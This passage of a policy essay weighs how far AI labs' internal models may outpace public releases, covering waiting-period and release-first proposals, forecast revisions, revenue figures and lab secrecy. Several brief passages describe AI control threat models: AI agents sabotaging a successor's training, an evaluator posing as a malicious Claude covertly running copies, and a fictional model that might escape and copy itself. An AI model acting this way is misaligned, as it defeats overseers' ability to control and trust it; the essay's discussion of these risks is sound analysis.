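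The post's largest concession on misuse is that delaying the release of a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon lowers the risk for the next few weeks or months. Over several years the effect is less clear, because a society that has used each model in turn is better prepared for the next. A lab could instead keep a permanent gap so that defenders always have better models than attackers, roughly as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The post considers this expensive and fragile, since one sudden release would give attackers a large improvement.

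The argument for delaying a public release to give defenders a head start is stronger for cybersecurity than for biology. Programmers can fix a software flaw within days of learning about it, so a head start of a few months helps a lot. Nobody can protect a population against a new virus that quickly. For biology, filters on the public model are probably more useful than a short delay.

Anthropic accepts part of the case against relying on secrecy. Its spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. At the time, the company was already using Model 2 heavily without having put it through every pre-release test. If Anthropic's answer is that it relies on monitoring and other internal safeguards instead, those safeguards have to be good enough for the work that *Beware delaying public deployment* presents as most dangerous.

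### Make the lab wait, or make it release first?

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a legal "speed limit" to stop AI from building its successors without human involvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a lab would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day version.

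Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The estimates assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland supports a longer wait and wants a cap on the computing power labs may use for AI research. The 14-day version would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four if Anthropic kept to it throughout.

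In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short. As an optimistic case, Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point of greatest danger. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to only 12 weeks.

A waiting period doesn't require a lab to sell a model, since the lab could let the 90 days pass, use the model for research and never release it. Dwarkesh Patel's *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026) would prevent this by requiring at least 90 days of public release before a lab may use a model to build its successor. Brinton's simpler rule would let labs use only publicly released models for internal research.

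The Mythos timeline shows how much these rules differ. Suppose a lab finishes a model on day 0 and needs 105 days to prepare a public version.

| Rule | First day of research use | Lab's head start over the public |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 105 days |
| 14-day wait | 14 | 91 days |
| 60-day wait | 60 | 45 days |
| 90-day wait | 90 | 15 days |
| Public release first (Brinton) | 105 | None |
| 90 days of public release first (Patel) | 195 | None; the public is 90 days ahead |

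The lab's release date would depend on the rule. With a waiting period alone, finishing the public version sooner does nothing for the lab's research. Under either release-first rule, each day saved brings research forward by a day, so the lab has a strong reason to release quickly. That would narrow the gap, but it would also tempt a lab to launch before its safeguards were ready. Patel expects labs to build filters and monitoring first. Someone outside the lab would probably have to check that they had.

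Patel argues that a model too dangerous to release because of misuse is also too dangerous to use for building its successor. If a lab's monitoring can't catch a customer who wants help with a bioweapon, he reasons, it can't be trusted to catch a group of AI agents sabotaging the next model's training. This argument is more persuasive when the danger comes from the model's own behaviour than when it comes from customers. A model that does exactly what its users ask would be fairly safe with a few thousand vetted employees but very dangerous with millions of strangers. Patel's rule reduces this problem by letting a lab release a version with safeguards. In his example, Anthropic could have used Mythos for research as long as Fable was on sale.

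But the safeguarded version would refuse some of the most important work. Patel would let it turn down frontier machine-learning research to stop rivals from using the model, as Fable 5 already did for pretraining. Ninety days of customers using it to write contracts and fix websites would then reveal little about how the model behaves when it designs its successor. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, supports the rule but also doubts that a public period without problems is strong evidence that a model is safe for research.

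*Beware delaying public deployment* treats help to rivals, which filters can reduce but not remove, as perhaps the biggest drawback of public release. Patel's rule would help rivals more, because for at least 90 days a foreign lab could study a model that its maker was not allowed to use for research. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average. Lifland expects a waiting period alone to cause a delay of about two months, which would leave most of that lead. A release-first rule would shrink that lead further, and Lifland doubts that the United States can slow down for long enough without an agreement with China.

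If only one lab adopted such a rule, the 90-day wait would probably put it behind its American rivals as well. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Patel wants his rule to apply to the whole industry for that reason. The programmer Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison (2026), made a stricter demand that any company calling for a slowdown while it has the best model should stop using that model internally. Howard doesn't favour a slowdown himself.

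A release-first rule costs a lab less revenue than withholding does. Brinton argues that the rule would not badly hurt labs' income, because a lab can charge for its best model for months before using it in research. The main expense is chips, and a lab short of them might technically satisfy the rule by charging an enormous price or allowing each customer only a few requests a day. A workable law would have to define how widely available a model must be to count as released.

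### Disclosure and outside access

Governments could also allow the gap between internal and released models but make sure that outsiders know about it. In June, Amodei argued that transparency laws such as SB 53 were no longer enough and that frontier models needed binding tests, as aircraft do. Anthropic's proposed framework would still require disclosure. The Decoder reports that companies would publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them.

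A report every six months could miss the entire period in which a model is useful inside the lab. Between late February and late September 2026, Anthropic's staff went from an early version of Mythos Preview to a model that METR's chart labels Model 4. In his November essay, Amodei instead proposes requiring a risk assessment each time a company starts to train a frontier model or to use one internally. The government could then block internal training and use as well as sales. Lifland supports giving it that power but expects the decisions to be contested, because nobody can yet measure these risks precisely.

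Outside evaluators can learn things that a company's own report might leave out. Wiblin describes a METR exercise in which a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic. The tester imagined being a malicious Claude and looked for ways to run copies of the model without the company noticing. Anthropic has since promised "employee-like access" for evaluators who work inside the company, and Amodei wants the law to require this of every frontier lab.

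How much evaluators can learn about a model depends on which version they receive. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI let METR test it without the usual safeguards, according to METR. Apollo Research, another evaluator, had to work with a version of Fable 5 that still blocked some AI research. An evaluator with access only to the filtered model can't measure how much the unfiltered one speeds up the lab's own work.

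Evaluators can warn the public about an internal model, but the public still can't use it. A lab could give independent safety researchers access to its best model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview for companies that defend important software. *Beware delaying public deployment* predicts that limited access would provide some of the benefits of a release, but argues that people learn what a model can do only when large numbers use it. Giving a few hundred researchers access would take few chips and make copying much easier to detect, so a lab could do it while the model was still too risky or too expensive to sell.

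## Do forecasts expect the gap to widen?

The internal-public gap can grow even if labs release their models exactly as quickly as before. As a first approximation,

capability gap = release lag × rate of progress

If AI models improve by 15 ECI points a year, close to the pace since 2024, a four-month lag between the strongest internal models and those for sale amounts to a gap of 5 points. If the pace triples, the same lag amounts to 15 points, almost twice the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

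*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic is already advancing about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times.

| Pace compared with the past | ECI points a year | Gap after a four-month lag | Lag that would keep the gap at 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 15 | 5 points | 4 months |
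| 1.3 times | 19.5 | 6.5 points | 3 months |
| 2 times | 30 | 10 points | 2 months |
| 3 times | 45 | 15 points | 40 days |

METR's estimate is not in ECI points, but ECI scores can be used as a rough check. The record score rose from 166 in early September 2026 to 174 by 11 November, a rate of about 42 points a year. That is nearly three times the old pace, but it is based on a single jump that is smaller than the usual uncertainty in a new model's score.

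Faster progress also gives customers more reason to leave a lab whose product lags. A product one month behind a rival's would trail it by 1.25 points at the old pace and 3.75 points at triple the pace. Labs might respond by releasing sooner. But if every leading lab holds its models back equally long, customers cannot find anything better, and the gap between internal and released models can grow without any lab losing sales.

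### What OpenBrain releases in AI 2027

The most detailed forecast of a lab's releases is a story, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which leads its rivals by three to nine months. The table covers the period before the story splits into two endings.

| Model | In use at OpenBrain | On sale | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | Early 2026 | Several rival models, one of them open-weight, have matched the older Agent-0 |
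| Agent-1-mini | – | Late 2026 | Rivals seem to be catching up again |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | No | OpenBrain cites its dangers and wants it for research |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | No | OpenBrain wants it for research |
| Agent-3-mini | – | July 2027 | Other American companies release models close to what OpenBrain had in January |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | No | OpenBrain wants it for research |

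In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain releases a new model only when rivals have nearly caught up with its current product, and each release is good enough to put it back in the lead. It sells its best model at first, but from late 2026 it sells a smaller, cheaper one instead.

AI 2027 describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that distils Agent-3-mini from Agent-3 so that serving customers won't take too many chips from research. Agent-3-mini is weaker than Agent-3 and ten times cheaper, but still better than a typical OpenBrain employee. Hardly anyone outside the company knows about the stronger models. Only about 200 of its researchers and 50 government officials know everything that Agent-2, an earlier model, can do.

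OpenBrain's official reason for withholding Agent-2 is that the model might be able to escape and copy itself. The company also sees little point in pausing to turn the model into a product while further training is still improving it quickly.

In the scenario AI 2027, AI has made OpenBrain's work on algorithms ten times faster by June 2027. Computing power accounts for the other half of progress and still grows at its normal rate, so overall progress is about five times faster than normal. At that pace, a public model four months behind the best internal one would trail it by 25 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The release of Agent-3-mini closes much of the gap in July, but the gap opens again two months later when OpenBrain has Agent-4 internally.

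### Who pays for OpenBrain's research

Sales pay for most of it. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, projects the leading company's finances by extending OpenAI's early growth.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4 billion | $14 billion | $45 billion | $140 billion |
| Cost of computing | $6 billion | $16 billion | $40 billion | $100 billion |
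| Share of computing that serves customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20%, falling to 13% |

Customers get a shrinking share of the chips, but the total grows so fast that the number serving them still rises, from the equivalent of about 75,000 Nvidia H100s in 2024 to about 2 million in 2027. Dean expects the share to fall because OpenBrain delays releasing its frontier models in 2027, when they become very useful for its own research.

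Dividing revenue by the chips that serve customers gives about $40,000 per chip in 2026 and $78,000 in 2027. OpenBrain would have to earn almost twice as much from each chip in the same year it stops selling its best models. A good student model could make that possible, because it runs on few chips and OpenBrain's rivals have nothing better to sell. If a rival were at the same level, prices would fall and that increase would be much harder.

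The forecast doesn't test this, because Dean extrapolates revenue from past growth and expected demand for AI "remote workers", not from the particular models OpenBrain puts on sale. Dean also calls the projected split of computing a best guess.

### How 2025 and 2026 turned out

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Revenue was slightly higher than predicted, with OpenAI bringing in about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, against a forecast of $18 billion.

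Revenue moved further ahead of forecasts in 2026. The scenario projected that the leading company's annualized revenue would reach $55 billion by the end of 2026, but Anthropic's had reached about $80 billion by the end of October. Anthropic's revenue for the whole year will also exceed Dean's forecast of $45 billion, even if fourth-quarter sales are no higher than third-quarter sales.

The forecast gave OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months, but AI Futures Project put the real gap between the top American companies at zero to two months. This matters for the release sequence because OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 from the public for six months before it sells Agent-3-mini. A company with a two-month lead that did the same could spend four of those months selling a worse product than its rivals, unless they were holding back models too.

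Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, months before OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 in the scenario, and for partly similar reasons. But Anthropic began selling a comparable model to the general public fifteen weeks later. Model 2 resembles Agent-2 more closely because Anthropic's staff used it heavily and the company had no plan to sell it, although its lead over public models was probably much smaller than Agent-2's.

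A commenter on the February assessment had expected a lab to keep a model like Agent-1 internal for at least four months, but guessed from the ten weeks between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 that the actual lag had shrunk to about one month. Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview also in February, which shows how quickly an impression of short lags can go out of date.

The forecasters have revised their timelines several times. When they published the scenario, 2027 was their most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the best people at every kind of mental work, but their median estimates were later. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland said the story's timeline was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. They aimed to make the story as plausible as such a detailed one can be.

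By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of coding had moved later, to 2029, and Lifland's to the early 2030s. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median had moved earlier, to mid-2028, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than expected. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimates slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

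The change in November was much larger. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, which would mean AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of the scenario. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless labs deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, even if it could hire the best people in the world.

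If the forecasts are right, the gap will widen even if the lag between internal use and release stays the same. But the forecasts have shifted so much in nine months that they are not very stable, and the latest change relies heavily on one estimate with a wide range. That change is also about the speed of progress, and is not direct evidence of how long labs will wait before releasing models.

### Why the lag itself might grow

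Dwarkesh Patel wants a law requiring AI labs to release each model before using it to build the next. Without one, he expects labs to wait longer and longer to release their models. He argues that releasing a model will bring a leading lab more drawbacks and fewer benefits over time.

A public release takes a lot of work that research doesn't need. The lab has to build filters and user interfaces, secure the model on its cloud partners' computers, prepare lawyers and press staff, and train the model for customers' tasks, such as designing slides. When a model can speed up research severalfold, every week of staff and chip time used for a release delays a much more valuable project.

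Patel also expects releases to become unpopular. He thinks AI is a year or two from doing some white-collar jobs from start to finish. If each new model then threatens another group of workers, a lab may fear that the government will punish it for releasing models but leave it alone if it only uses them in-house. The June order on Fable 5 partly fits this fear, since it took the model away from every customer while Anthropic's American staff could keep using it.

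Patel argues that a lab would earn far more in the long run by reaching superintelligence first than by selling a little more of what it has today. He cites a leaked investor letter by the fund Situational Awareness. The fund estimates that Anthropic itself accounts for a third of all use of Claude, up from less than a tenth in the first half of 2026, and that more than 70% of Anthropic's computing goes to training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude. Patel concludes that the labs are really companies built around self-improving AI "that happen to be serving users on the way".

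The figures don't fully support that conclusion. If customers use less than 30% of Anthropic's computing, serving them cost at most 17 cents per dollar of sales in the third quarter, not the 40 cents assumed in the budget for a trailing lab. Each sale then leaves more money for research, but research also costs more, so a lab selling models six months behind a rival's would still cover less than two-thirds of its costs. Revenue from users pays for nearly all the chips, even though serving those users may take only a minority of them.

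His point about the work of releasing a model is stronger in the short run than the long run. Anthropic did move staff from other teams to build safeguards for Fable 5. But a model that can do most of a lab's research should also be able to write user interfaces and test filters. Public hostility and the fear of government action would not shrink as models improve in the way that this work would, so they are better reasons to expect a lasting increase in the lag.

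Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis had made a more political version of the forecast in August. According to Wallstreetcn's Chinese news item *Anthropic和OpenAI，模型越强越“不敢发布”*, he said that releases were slowing markedly and that the gap between public and internal models was growing. He said labs were adding overly strict filters to reassure regulators while still using their newest models to build the next ones. He expected this to make it harder for open-weight developers to catch up.

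His prediction of slower releases soon looked wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI each launched a new flagship within about two weeks and another in November. His claim about the gap may still be right, because labs can release models often and keep a better one in reserve each time.

### Could a lab keep its best model secret?

A lab can announce a model without selling it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. In AI Futures Project's 2025 essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo made the more extreme forecast that labs would hide what they had. He guessed that labs usually announced a frontier capability three to nine months after it first existed. He predicted that a lab with AGI would try to stay quiet for longer, even while using the system to build stronger ones.

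Kokotajlo suggests that a lab's leaders would want secrecy because they would fear a public backlash and fear that rivals would race harder. They might also fear that someone would shut the project down. He notes that the Manhattan Project's leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing its funding. But he doubts that secrecy would slow rivals much, since he thinks they will race as hard as they can anyway and that China's government would find out through spying.

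AI would make secrets easier to keep because fewer people would need to know them. A small group of researchers could direct thousands of AI workers. These workers would never leave the lab, and the lab could read all their messages and erase their memories. It could also use AI to watch its human staff for leaks. Kokotajlo expects the White House to be told about the project, because a president who already knew would be less likely to side with a whistleblower.

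Such a lab would still need money. It could keep selling weaker models, which cost less to run and need less protection. It could let a few firms that earn a lot from each hour of skilled thinking, such as quantitative traders, use a stronger model, or it could compete with them directly. Investors might also fund a short period of secret research because they had already seen the lab's products succeed. Governments might fund it too, but officials would then want to know what they were paying for.

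The events of 2026 fit the forecast of delayed sales better than the forecast of secrecy. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six weeks after first giving it to staff, and disclosed Model 2 in a published report. Both disclosures took much less than three months, although each model's abilities may have existed for some time before the earliest date we can count from. The comparison also leaves out any models that labs have kept hidden.

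### Why labs might keep releasing their best models

The simplest reason to expect public release is that labs need money, and some of the AI researchers interviewed in 2025 gave this reason when they predicted it. Labs have signed contracts for computing that run years ahead. A lab that expected to automate research within months could perhaps cover its costs with savings and borrowed money until then, but one that expected to need five more years could not. How much a lab can withhold therefore depends partly on how soon it expects to automate research.

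In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus treats the general release of a Mythos-class model as proof that competition outweighs caution. He says Anthropic called the model dangerous, then added some guardrails and sold it to anyone who would pay, because it was racing everyone else. He compares this with OpenAI's 2019 warnings about GPT-2, which some of Anthropic's founders helped write.

Competition probably played a part, but Marcus makes the safeguards sound trivial. They took months of work and removed from the public version much of the cyber ability that had worried Anthropic. His argument also doesn't easily explain why Anthropic kept Model 2 for its own use through a summer of strong competition.

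In *Edition 15* of a newsletter on the AI industry, Patience (2026) argues that open-weight models can set prices without winning market share. In October, Meta gave away a model that runs on two desktop computers, three days after it began selling a stronger one. If a free model is good enough for a task, a lab can't charge much for a paid one of similar quality. Its profits then have to come from models that are clearly better than the free ones, which limits how far the models it sells can trail its best.

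But thin profits on access could also push a lab towards keeping its best model and selling finished products instead.

Leaks are a good reason to doubt that labs can keep secrets, but a weaker reason to expect releases. Fortune learned of Mythos Preview a month after Anthropic's staff started using it, and more than two dozen people spoke to Mills about the models that Anthropic and OpenAI had in November. Neither leak obliged a company to sell anything. A leak could even make a release less likely, if the public learns that a lab has a frightening model and demands that the lab not release it.

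The last objection is that AI may progress more slowly than the scenario assumes. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting group that worked on the scenario's timeline, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as its co-authors did. It quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who was asked what was holding coding agents back and answered, "Actually making it work."

Early measurements supported the doubters. In a METR trial, experienced open-source programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. Anthropic's technical staff later reported that AI roughly doubled their coding speed, but AI Futures Project points out that research as a whole would speed up much less, because experiments also need computing power. If AI barely accelerates research, a four-month lag will still equal a gap of about 5 points, and labs will gain less by keeping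 a model to themselves.

METR's estimate for Anthropic is now the best evidence against this view, though it covers only one company. Even the low end of its range, 1.3 times the old pace, would be an acceleration. It isn't yet clear whether the acceleration will last, since some of it may come from a one-off gain or from the very large amount of computing power Anthropic added in 2026.

### What would count against each forecast

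Each forecast depends on an assumption about sales, though in most cases the forecaster doesn't spell it out.

| Forecast | Assumption about sales | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues: a lab sells small models and keeps the large ones | A distilled model can remain the best on the market | A lab that does this loses customers to a rival selling its best |
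| Patel: the lag will grow | Current sales matter little next to the reward for being first | Labs release each top model as quickly as before while research speeds up |
| AI Futures Project: labs will hide AGI | A lab can train its best model without customers and pay for it with older products | Training comes to depend on data from millions of customers |
| Wallstreetcn's report of Dylan Patel: politics slows releases | Customers will put up with strict filters and older models | Labs release stronger models more often, with looser filters |
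| Marcus: labs will sell even what they call dangerous | No lab can afford to leave its best model off the market | A lab keeps a clearly better general model for a year and goes on growing |
| Patience: open-weight models hold prices down | Buyers won't pay extra for a model that is no better than a free one | A lab earns high profits from a model that an open-weight rival has matched |
| FutureSearch: automating research takes much longer | Labs must live on sales of ordinary AI tools for years | Research stays at twice its old pace or faster |

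Kokotajlo himself lists the third observation as something that would make secrecy impossible. Labs already learn from how customers use their products, but no public evidence suggests that their best research models need that information.

The models that Anthropic and OpenAI plotted for November 2026 will provide an early test of Dwarkesh Patel's forecast. If neither lab has sold a model comparable to its own November one by the middle of March 2027, the public will have waited longer than the fifteen weeks it waited for a model like Mythos Preview. Fifteen weeks of progress adds about 4 ECI points at the old pace and nearly 9 at twice that pace. At the faster pace, a lab could therefore release its November model after a slightly shorter delay than Fable 5's and still leave the public further behind in the meantime.
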